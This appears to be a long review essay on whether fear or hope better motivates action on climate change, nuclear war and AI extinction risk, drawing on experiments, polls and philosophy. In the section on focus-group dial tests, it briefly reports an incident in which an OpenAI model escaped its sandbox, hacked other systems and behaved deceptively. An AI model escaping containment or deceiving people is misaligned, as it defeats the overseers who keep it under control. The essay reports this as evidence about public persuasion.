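*Hopium or empowering hope* (2023) is a meta-analysis of 46 studies of hope and climate engagement (action, intentions, support for policies and seeking information). In the 24 experimental studies, messages meant to inspire hope had an average effect size of only 0.08. Messages saying that society could solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Messages about what the reader personally could do averaged 0.18, but only two studies tested them.

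Without one outlier, the messages that raised hope the most were not the ones that raised engagement the most. So a hopeful message may work for reasons other than hope. Only three of the 24 experiments tested whether any increase in engagement lasted.

Effects this small are normal for climate messages. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 experiments with 76,033 participants and also found an average effect of 0.08, with a smaller effect on support for policies than on belief. The health experiments averaged 0.29, but the two averages can't be used to compare fear's effect in the two fields, because Rode and colleagues pooled every kind of message, from religious appeals to facts about the economy. They had too few studies of emotion to separate fear from hope.

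A newer analysis from the University of Geneva found more support for emotional appeals. Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch compared 15 communication strategies across 71 studies with 216,000 participants, according to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*. Almost all the strategies helped, and emotional ones did significantly better than scientific evidence alone. But the emotional messages Swissinfo mentions used storytelling and wonder at nature. Neither its report nor Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action* gives a separate result for fear, so the analysis is poor evidence for using fear.

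Other experiments found no advantage for emotion. Rode and colleagues found no significant differences between types of message. In *The role of emotion in climate change communication*, researchers randomly assigned 3,463 people to hear a control recording or one of six messages about extreme weather, some neutral and some emotional. All six messages raised worry and support for government action by about the same amount. The only difference was that people were more willing to share a neutral script when the speaker read it with emotion rather than flatly. Together with the result from 63 countries, this suggests that emotion does more to spread a message than to change what people support.

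### What surveys add about hope and dread

Hope appears to have a much larger effect in surveys than in the experiments. Across the 39 studies in *Hopium or empowering hope* that measured both hope and engagement, more hopeful people were more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, more than four times the experimental effect. The most likely reason is that much of the correlation does not come from hope causing action. People who join a campaign may become more hopeful as a result, and cheerful people may be both more hopeful and more engaged.

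The kind of hope also matters. Hope about being able to act correlated positively with engagement (0.40), while hope based on the idea that climate change isn't really a problem correlated negatively (−0.40). A campaigner who tries to make people "more hopeful" could encourage either kind.

Similar problems affect the widely appealing idea that moderate fear moves people to act and overwhelming fear paralyses them. *The Ecology of Fear and Climate Change* (Ballet, Bazin and Petit, 2022) develops this idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that excessive fear could keep people from changing their habits. Some British data seem to support it. As part of the 63-country project, 418 people in the UK rated how strongly they were feeling each of ten emotions. Support for climate policies was higher among those who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread.

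If dread is just very strong fear, this is what Dewey would have expected. But the participants rated their general feelings at that moment, not their feelings about the climate, and they did so after answering the policy questions. Fear and dread usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. All ten emotions plus gender explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Ten emotions and three outcomes gave thirty possible links, and one or two would probably have appeared by chance. The emotions as a group did not predict tree planting. The finding is worth repeating in an experiment, but campaigners can't yet use it to judge when fear becomes dread.

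### The efficacy problem

The health research suggests a general argument against frightening people about shared dangers:

1. A frightening message only works if people believe they can do something that will reduce the danger.
2. Nothing that one person can do will noticeably reduce a shared danger.
3. Therefore, frightening messages about shared dangers should fail.

The extended parallel process model predicts that fear appeals will fail when people doubt that the recommended action would work or that they can take it, because they then suppress the fear instead of acting on it. Climate campaigners have trouble meeting both conditions, since larger actions are more effective but harder for one person to take. Most people can give up meat, but one person's diet won't stop the heatwaves. A carbon tax in every large economy would do far more, but no reader can impose one.

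Philosophers disagree about whether individual action has so little effect. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that going for a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car makes no difference to the harm from climate change. But Garrett Cullity's estimates suggest that if emissions cause 500,000 deaths a year for a thousand years, and each person in a rich country is responsible for about one two-billionth of them, then each is responsible for a quarter of a death. That is a strong moral reason to cut one's emissions, but it does little to make a fear appeal more effective, because the harm will almost certainly fall on someone else.

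A campaigner could try to make people believe that their action will work, whether or not it will. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends something similar, though without the deceit. He thinks it can make sense to act as if a hoped-for result is likely to avoid losing heart, as a seriously ill patient might. But confidence can also make the danger look smaller. An optimistic message about emissions levelling off, tested by the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, made people more hopeful but less motivated to act, largely because climate change now seemed less of a risk.

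The first premise is too strong, because in the health experiments fear still had some effect on attitudes and intentions when the message didn't mention efficacy. The conclusion is also too strong, since the frightening message in the 63-country study increased sharing. But the results for policy support among the unconvinced, and perhaps for tree planting, look much as the argument predicts. A fairer claim would be that fear of a shared danger does not easily lead people to do anything that takes effort.

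### Fear of becoming a worse person

One proposal in environmental ethics is for people to fear moral corruption instead of fires and floods. Moral corruption here means seeing what they ought to do about climate change and finding excuses not to do it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has argued that climate change makes this kind of self-deception unusually easy. A parent who fears setting a bad example to her children can respond effectively by voting for a greener party or giving up meat, because doing so preserves her integrity even if the planet keeps warming.

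Appealing to people's fear of failing in their duty to act is a clever way around the second premise, but it shifts their attention from the danger to their own conscience. Someone who mainly wants a clear conscience may choose whatever feels most virtuous, such as a strict diet, over a dull letter to a legislator that would do more good. The appeal is also a poor way to reach the undecided, because people have to accept that they have a duty before they can fear failing in it.

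None of these studies tested the proposal directly, and the closest evidence is mixed. In the Geneva analysis, messages about individual and collective responsibility were the only kind with little or no effect, and Brosch told Sustainability Online that they may even provoke resistance. A message about Americans' shared guilt for past emissions was among the weaker ones that Goldwert and colleagues tested. But the Geneva researchers found that moral and religious considerations worked well, and in the American study, a message that described national parks as sacred and pollution as a stain on them increased real donations more than any other. That message asked people to fear for the purity of the landscape rather than for their own character, so moral language seems to help as long as it doesn't accuse the reader.

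### What a group can do

The more common reply is that the second premise is about the wrong agent. Voters can pass a law together even though no single voter can, and a person who believes this may act as part of the group. *From individual to collective climate emotions and actions* (Brosch, 2024) reviews evidence that emotions people feel as members of a group can override calculations of self-interest. This matters to campaigners because a person making such a calculation may decide not to help, reasoning that the movement will either succeed without them or fail anyway.

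The best test comes from Goldwert and colleagues, who recruited 31,324 people in the United States and compared 17 messages with a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Some of the outcomes were real actions, including donations and letters that the researchers delivered to representatives. One of the most successful messages appealed to collective efficacy by explaining how letters, donations and marches had helped win climate laws, and also told people that activism would make them happier and bring them friends.

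Another message paired fear with efficacy, as the health research recommends. It described stronger hurricanes, ruined food supplies and terrible heat, stressed that children and the poor would suffer most, and then said that collective action and innovation could prevent this. The supplement allows a comparison of the two, adjusted for how long each message took. The figures are increases over the control group in percentage points:

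| Outcome | Fear, injustice and efficacy | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | 4 | 8 |
| Political action | 1 (not significant) | 4 |
| Financial action | 5 | 6 |
| Lifestyle changes | 1 (not significant) | 6 |

The frightening message did worse on every outcome, but only slightly worse on the financial one, which combined real donations with a promise to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. Fundraisers could reasonably find that somewhat reassuring. But it is unclear how much of the effect came from fear, because Goldwert and colleagues did not test the same message without the frightening part, or without the part about injustice.

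The collective-efficacy message also had an unfair advantage. In it, the researchers asked people whether sharing a video or donating to activists could help fight climate change, and those who said no saw the word "Wrong!" before the correct answer. Soon afterwards, the researchers invited the same people to share a video and donate. Some of them presumably did what they had just been told was right. Goldwert and colleagues tried to test whether the effects lasted, but only a quarter of participants came back two weeks later, too few to tell.

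Even so, the result helps to explain why the hopeful messages about society had so little effect. Telling people that humanity can solve a problem gives them no particular reason to act themselves. The American message also explained how a letter from someone like the reader had contributed to a law. An existential-risk organisation could imitate that only if it had a comparable success to describe, and the climate movement has had several decades to achieve such successes.

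### When the action costs almost nothing

The last reply is that some actions take so little effort that they hardly need to work. The philosopher Aaron Maltais says that voting for a greener party has a tiny effect but also places only a tiny burden on the voter. Signing a petition takes less than a minute. A frightened person might do it without believing that it will achieve much, just as people press a pedestrian crossing button that may not be connected to anything.

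This fits the evidence fairly well. Health researchers found that fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and the frightening climate message increased sharing but not the tedious work of planting trees. The effect was modest for writing to a representative, which takes more effort than sharing a post. In the American experiment, about 34% of the control group wrote a letter supporting climate action, compared with about 37% of those who saw the message combining fear and efficacy and about 38% of those who saw the collective-efficacy message.

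Three extra letters for every hundred readers would be a good result for a campaign that reaches millions, if the effect held up outside a paid survey. But easy actions avoid the efficacy problem only for the person doing them. The organisation still has to turn signatures into a law, and a legislator who knows that signing took ten seconds may not give it much weight. It is also unclear whether sharing an alarming post reduces the danger, and some people may share one simply to feel less alone with the fear.

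## How people respond to messages about extinction

The health and climate experiments can only suggest how people react to a warning that everyone might die. The older direct evidence concerns nuclear war, and much of it comes from one television film. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, set in Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it, a record for a television film.

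ABC called its film *The Day After* apolitical, so campaigners asked viewers to act. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted to stop the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and rallies. A coalition of groups also advertised a phone number, 800-NUCLEAR, and sent callers a free kit with tips on writing to Congress. Conservatives expected mass panic. David Gergen, President Reagan's communications director, thought the film would leave many people feeling hopeless.

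### How far *The Day After* moved opinion

The television film *The Day After* hardly changed Americans' views on nuclear war or defence. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by phone on the night of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The only surprise was a swing towards Reagan, whose arms build-up the nuclear freeze campaigners opposed.

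Other polls had similar results. Overpeck cites one from George Washington University in which support for the freeze stayed the same, and another in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after watching. Support for the freeze had little room to grow, since up to eight in ten Americans already backed it in 1982. A film that shows a danger without recommending a response also lets opponents recommend their own, as the administration did. Straight after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that the film showed why the United States kept nuclear weapons, which was to make sure that nobody used them.

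Americans' worry about nuclear war barely rose after the film *The Day After* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun and kill crops. This may be because people were worried already. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) follows a question that pollsters repeated through 1983. In June, 51% of respondents said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. The figure was 59% in late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film and Sagan's warnings had appeared. The larger rise, between June and September, coincided with a real event, though polls like these can't prove what caused it.

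*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found larger effects in a household survey that questioned people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

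That combination doesn't fit the extended parallel process model well. One possible explanation is that stating an intention takes no effort, and Crossen and colleagues found no matching increase in people joining antinuclear groups. Another is that people can feel less powerful than before and still think a letter is worth writing. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, so the weeks of publicity may have mattered as much as the film.

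Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, set out to test a prediction like the model's, that a frightening film with no clear remedy would weaken viewers' intention to prevent nuclear war. He and his colleagues questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and 316 other students who hadn't seen it. The viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterward. This doesn't obviously support the prediction, but viewers could dislike nuclear weapons more without intending to do anything about them.

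In a study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, which Powell also describes, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished nuclear concern, which meant worrying often about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, which meant thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't pull through. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less so. The finding about despair may only reflect that alienated teenagers are gloomier about everything, including war. Still, the result resembles the British finding on fear and dread of climate change. A higher estimate of the chance of extinction is therefore not necessarily a sign that a message has succeeded, because some of the people who give that estimate may be less likely to help.

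The film may have had its greatest effect on Reagan, who wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell thinks it began a change of mind that showed years later in Reagan's arms negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, while Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Both could be right. If Powell is right, the film influenced one of the few viewers who could do something about the danger.

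### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Experiments on messages about AI are newer and mostly smaller. One of the earliest was a master's dissertation at Oxford by a student named Johanna, who summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. She used questions from 2023 polls and probably ran the study that summer, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The funding programme Lightspeed Grants helped pay for it.

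Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers rated the fearful article less credible than the others, and its effect would probably have been larger if they had found it more believable.

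Which article won the most support depended on the policy. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with the control group. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Those readers also had more faith that regulation would work, which fits the health finding on response efficacy.

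Both the hopeful and the fearful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risks in the next six months. Johanna didn't check whether they did. She acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the wording could explain the differences. It is best to treat the study as a promising first attempt, made when most people had thought very little about AI.

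In an even simpler pilot study, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article that explained superintelligence through a comparison with a child who has to run a business. Afterwards, 52% said their concern about catastrophic risks from AI had increased moderately or a lot, and 56% said the same about their support for federal regulation. Because people were judging how much they had just changed, they may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted. But the result suggests that a plain explanation can raise concern without much effort to frighten anyone.

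### When extinction has to compete with jobs and children

Johanna compared her articles with reading nothing, but campaigners also need to know whether a message about extinction works better than one about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public with the risks of AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

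The researchers used a best-worst choice method. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. Each time, they picked the most and least compelling of the four. If someone picks A as the best and D as the worst, we know how they rank every pair except B and C. Each person saw each message about three times, and the researchers can put all 18 on one scale. A message scores zero if people picked it as best and worst equally often. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method doesn't let people call everything important.

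Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second, with weapons of mass destruction some way behind and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. However, it does support the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on everyday harms and use the pressure to win laws that also cover catastrophes.

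The method has two weaknesses. It only ranks messages against each other, without a control group, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people. It also relies on people knowing what would move them, and they often don't. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users. Shreedhar says in LSE's *how climate movements can use social media* that people had asked for gentle, polite messages, but that urgent ones with pictures of local floods did better. People who say that messages about extinction don't move them could be wrong in the same way.

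A message about jobs, the winning theme, may be compelling without leading anyone to write to a politician. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### Do people avoid the subject because it is about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to mortality avoidance. Drawing on terror management theory, they argue that people dismiss messages that remind them of death, but they admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

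Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the theory's predictions in the health evidence. Seismic's own results also count against the theory. Its theme about weapons of mass destruction did better than the one about existential risk, although such weapons are at least as deadly a subject as rogue AI. In focus groups, the theme about children led people to bring up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also show that Google searches for "AI suicide" soared after such a death in 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People were evidently willing to seek out a story about one boy's death.

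The best evidence for avoidance comes from the Cold War. In a 1981 Newsweek poll that Powell cites, 47% of Americans said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they often worried about it. People may have avoided the subject because it reminded them of death or, as the extended parallel process model would suggest, because they saw nothing they could do about it. In the first case, campaigners should avoid mentioning death, but in the second they can mention it as long as they also offer people something useful to do.

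Trippenbach and colleagues' results better fit their other explanation, that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has seen an AI take over the world. The researchers use this to explain why nuclear war could hold the public's attention in 1983, when millions still remembered bombed cities. Given what the polls found, they overstate the case when they say *The Day After* changed opinion and policy, but their point about memory is a good one.

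### The distraction hypothesis

Many critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, even if people put those harms first when they have to choose. Researchers call this worry the distraction hypothesis. A *Nature* editorial argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that people should discuss actual risks instead. The essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial's argument.

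*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that tested for this distraction. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in the US and UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

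The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were true, the same headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
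| How likely they are (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less, which suggests that the message distracted them. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. All the other changes were increases, though only one was significant. On this evidence, reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, and it may make them slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

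Critics could fairly reply that they meant competition for the limited time, space and money of officials, editors and funders. Someone filling in a survey can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a minister can't spend the same hour on both. Hoes and Gilardi studied ordinary people who had just read five headlines. They show that the public can worry about both dangers, which answers the objection about public concern, but they did not test the one about officials, editors and funders.

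### How fear can succeed and still lose

Fear of extinction raised concern in Johanna's and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments but came last in Seismic's. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each message was compared with. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 12% after reading about extinction and 15% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message works, but a best-worst test of the two messages would rank it last.

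The ratings in the Zurich experiments help explain why extinction might be the weaker message. People thought AI was less able to cause existential catastrophes than immediate harms, and that such catastrophes were less likely, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. The end of humanity would surely do more damage than biased software, so perhaps many of them had a milder disaster in mind, or didn't take the scenario seriously enough to think it through. Either way, people felt less susceptible to the existential threat, and describing the catastrophe in more detail wouldn't change that.

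People also don't always prioritize what they worry about. In December 1983, 60% of Americans worried a lot about nuclear war, but only 18% named it as the country's top concern, while 52% named the economy. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

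A campaigner can truthfully report that most people are worried about extinction and still find that few will act on it. Campaigners can more easily move people with a message about jobs, because it concerns a problem people already have. But that message may also attract supporters who want retraining schemes and have no interest in a ban on superintelligence.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

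Trippenbach and colleagues cite "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the kind of message that most people will dismiss. The phrase is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Soares talk about the book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then questions from the audience.

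Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at the start and end of the evening and matched the answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and this rise was a move from one range to the next. The average rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their estimates aren't forecasts of what will happen.

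Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could also mean that the people who knew least became much surer of themselves after an hour with one persuasive speaker. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

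The speaker helped to write the study, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer that seemed expected of them. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk on human extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the public, but it does show that a blunt message about death doesn't drive everyone away, and that people who are already interested can become more worried. An organisation looking for committed volunteers may care more about such people than about the average voter.

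### A real incident and the warnings of company heads

The most recent evidence comes from two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, so that researchers could see which passages they liked. Engagious reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), but didn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research.

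The script had four steps. It began with problems that people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to emerging problems, then to future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humans by itself, and ended with proposals such as government testing and a "kill switch". The familiar complaints were meant to build credibility so that listeners would take the unfamiliar one seriously, which raises the question of whether this approach is fair to them or manipulative.

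In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, perhaps because they distrusted the executives. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident.

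The new script was much more persuasive. Most people hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. This fits the rest of the evidence well, because people's doubts about extinction are mainly about whether it could happen. A real case can address those doubts in a way that stronger wording can't. The same thing may have happened in 1983, when worry about nuclear war rose after the attack on the airliner and not after the film.

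The comparison isn't clean, though, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, revising one passage to admit openly how much the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small and informal to measure the size of an effect. Listeners may also have concluded more from the incident than it shows. A model breaking out of its sandbox and hacking a company is good evidence that AI can escape control for a time, but killing everyone would require much more than that.

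In Engagious's first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but accepted particular rules. Together with Johanna's result on the hopeful article, these findings suggest that campaigners don't need to frighten people about extinction to win support for moderate safety laws, though they may need to for something as drastic as a pause.

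### What people do afterwards

Nobody in the Oxford, Seismic, Zurich, Harvard or Engagious studies had to give money, and none of the researchers checked a month later whether the effects had lasted. Hoes and Gilardi gave people a petition to sign, but their main results concern what people thought. In late 2025, Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, complained that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (2025), he asked for about $53,000 to test messages about different harms, and proposed to measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. The lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

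In March 2026 the lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, measuring their willingness to act on different harms from AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the trial to argue that campaigners should open with something other than extinction risk. But willingness to act was self-reported, and after *The Day After* many more people said they would campaign than seem to have done so. For donations, the nearest experimental evidence is the American climate study.

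## When it makes sense to fear extinction

Whether people should fear extinction depends partly on whether the fear is fitting, meaning that the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it. Experiments on persuasion can't show whether people should be afraid, because a campaign can frighten them about a danger that doesn't exist. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) describes the relevant kind of danger as a probability of harm to something of value, so both the size and the likelihood of the harm matter.

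The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or morally good to feel. Ferguson's *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) gives the example of a scuba diver in trouble, who may have every reason to be afraid but will find it harder to reach the surface safely if she panics. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* describes a recently widowed parent whose grief fits the loss, but who might harm the children by feeling all of it.

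As Yao explains, D'Arms and Jacobson warned philosophers against concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it, a mistake they called the moralistic fallacy. In the argument about extinction, a critic could make this mistake by concluding that teenagers have nothing to fear because frightening them is cruel, and a campaigner could make a similar one by concluding that they have something to fear because fear brings in donations.

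### A spider, a flight and a 1% chance of extinction

Fear of a harmless spider doesn't fit the actual danger, however common the fear is. But it does fit the evidence of someone who has good reason to think the spider is deadly. People who worry about extinction can also only go by their evidence, so they won't necessarily have been foolish if the catastrophe never comes.

Flying carries a small danger, so slight unease on a plane may be fitting, but terror isn't. Olson, reviewing D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), points out that people can know a plane crash is much less likely than a car crash and stay just as afraid.

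Suppose there is a 1% chance of human extinction in the next ten years. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. This figure is an average, since extinction would kill everyone but probably won't happen. Each person also faces a 1% chance of being killed, which is about the risk of taking 100,000 flights if the chance of dying on each one is one in ten million. Some fear is therefore fitting.

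It is harder to say how much fear extinction merits. Nobody can be 80 million times as afraid of extinction as of a single death. Mason argues that whether an emotion is proportionate also depends on how much it occupies someone's attention and how strongly it drives them to act. In one of Mason's examples, Tony correctly sees that something is only mildly dangerous, but his fear is still disproportionate because he can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. By that standard, a 1% chance of extinction might merit enough fear to make people learn about the danger and support precautions, but probably not enough to keep them awake every night.

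### The case for arousing fear

Someone who wants to defend frightening messages about extinction could argue as follows:

1. Human extinction is a real and grave danger.
2. People under-react to very large, abstract losses.
3. Fear makes people take in a danger that they already accept in theory.
4. Therefore, frightening people about extinction gives them a better grasp of their situation.

This argument works even if the danger is unlikely. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, mentions nuclear weapons, more destructive weapons that people may yet invent, and technologies that could cause a disaster by accident.

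The claim that people under-react is based on psychological numbness, in which feelings don't keep up with the size of a loss. News of a million deaths doesn't feel a thousand times worse than news of a thousand. Extinction may be an extreme case of this. Schubert and two colleagues tested Parfit's guess about how most people compare a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone, and found that people generally don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

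That result may not be a sign of numbness, because someone who believes that nobody is harmed by never being born could calmly reach the same view. A better example of numbness may be the people in the Zurich experiments who rated the impact of existential catastrophes about the same as that of AI's immediate harms.

Ferguson's example of a driver shows how fear could help. A driver who once narrowly avoided a collision remembers it as she approaches the same junction, and imagines how much worse it could have been. She already knew that junctions were dangerous, but now she slows down.

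Campaigners might be able to improve people's grasp of the danger of extinction without frightening them, by encouraging them to reflect. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Schubert's team suspected that people who think carefully are more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad, and suggested this approach. It would probably reach fewer people than fear would, since most readers of a campaign page don't stay long enough to reflect.

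### Hans Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further than this defence and argued that people have a duty to seek out fear. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, considerably influenced the German Greens. Jonas thought modern technology had given people the power to ruin the lives of generations they would never meet, while their feelings still responded mainly to people close to them. He also thought people don't act on a duty unless they feel its force, so they had to make themselves fear for future generations through "an effort of reason and imagination".

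Jonas also argued that, under uncertainty, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success. His reason, as Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* explains, was that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He called his approach a "heuristics of fear". Ferguson connects the phrase with the Greek word for discovery, since people often learn how much they value something by imagining its loss. Jonas admitted that people don't always fear most what most deserves fear, and called fear only an "extremely useful first word".

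Ferguson argues that Jonas's duty to fear is best understood as a duty to imagine. This is a reply to the objection that people can't have a duty to feel afraid because they can't do so on command. People can choose whether to picture a terrible future, even if they can't choose how it makes them feel. Read this way, the duty is reasonable but much milder than it first sounds.

Ferguson also suggests that Jonas may have overrated fear, since people can respond to a reasoned argument without much emotion. Ferguson adds that Jonas never said who should be afraid or how much, so it is unclear whether the duty to be afraid applies to young children.

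### Alison McQueen on fear and hope

The political theorist Alison McQueen gives a more practical defence of using fear in climate appeals. She accepts that fear-mongering is wrong, and takes it to mean frightening people when a rational person would feel no fear. Her example is American crime reporting in the 1990s. Violent crime fell steeply, but the number of murder stories on network news rose by an estimated 600% between 1990 and 1998. She argues that many climate appeals do the opposite, because people tend to ignore or underestimate the risks, and fear can correct the mistake.

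This argument is weaker for extinction. Climate scientists broadly agree about what is happening, so McQueen can compare the public's beliefs with theirs and show that people worry too little. Experts disagree so much about how likely extinction is that a message could correct complacency if one expert's estimate is right and wildly exaggerate the risk if another's is.

McQueen's worries about hope may apply to extinction even more than to climate change. She grants that hope can be reasonable. An injured hiker with a 10% chance of survival may do better if she plans her next family holiday, which she can do without overestimating her chances. But people tend to think an outcome is more likely when they want it, and those who enjoy imagining a desired future tend to work less hard for it. They may also trust that a new technology or a competent government will save them. Someone who hopes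 AI companies will solve the safety problem has an easy excuse to do nothing. McQueen admits she knows of no evidence on how often hopeful messages have this effect, although Hornsey and Fielding found that an optimistic message about emissions reduced people's motivation.

McQueen proposes combining the two emotions in what she calls civic fear. She takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that fear makes people deliberate, but that nobody deliberates about hopeless things. Speakers should therefore make the danger feel close to people who are too confident, and give those who have lost hope a reason to think they can still prevent it. McQueen also wants speakers to encourage courage, because political action is often hard. This is more honest than telling people that saving the world is easy, though it may attract less support.

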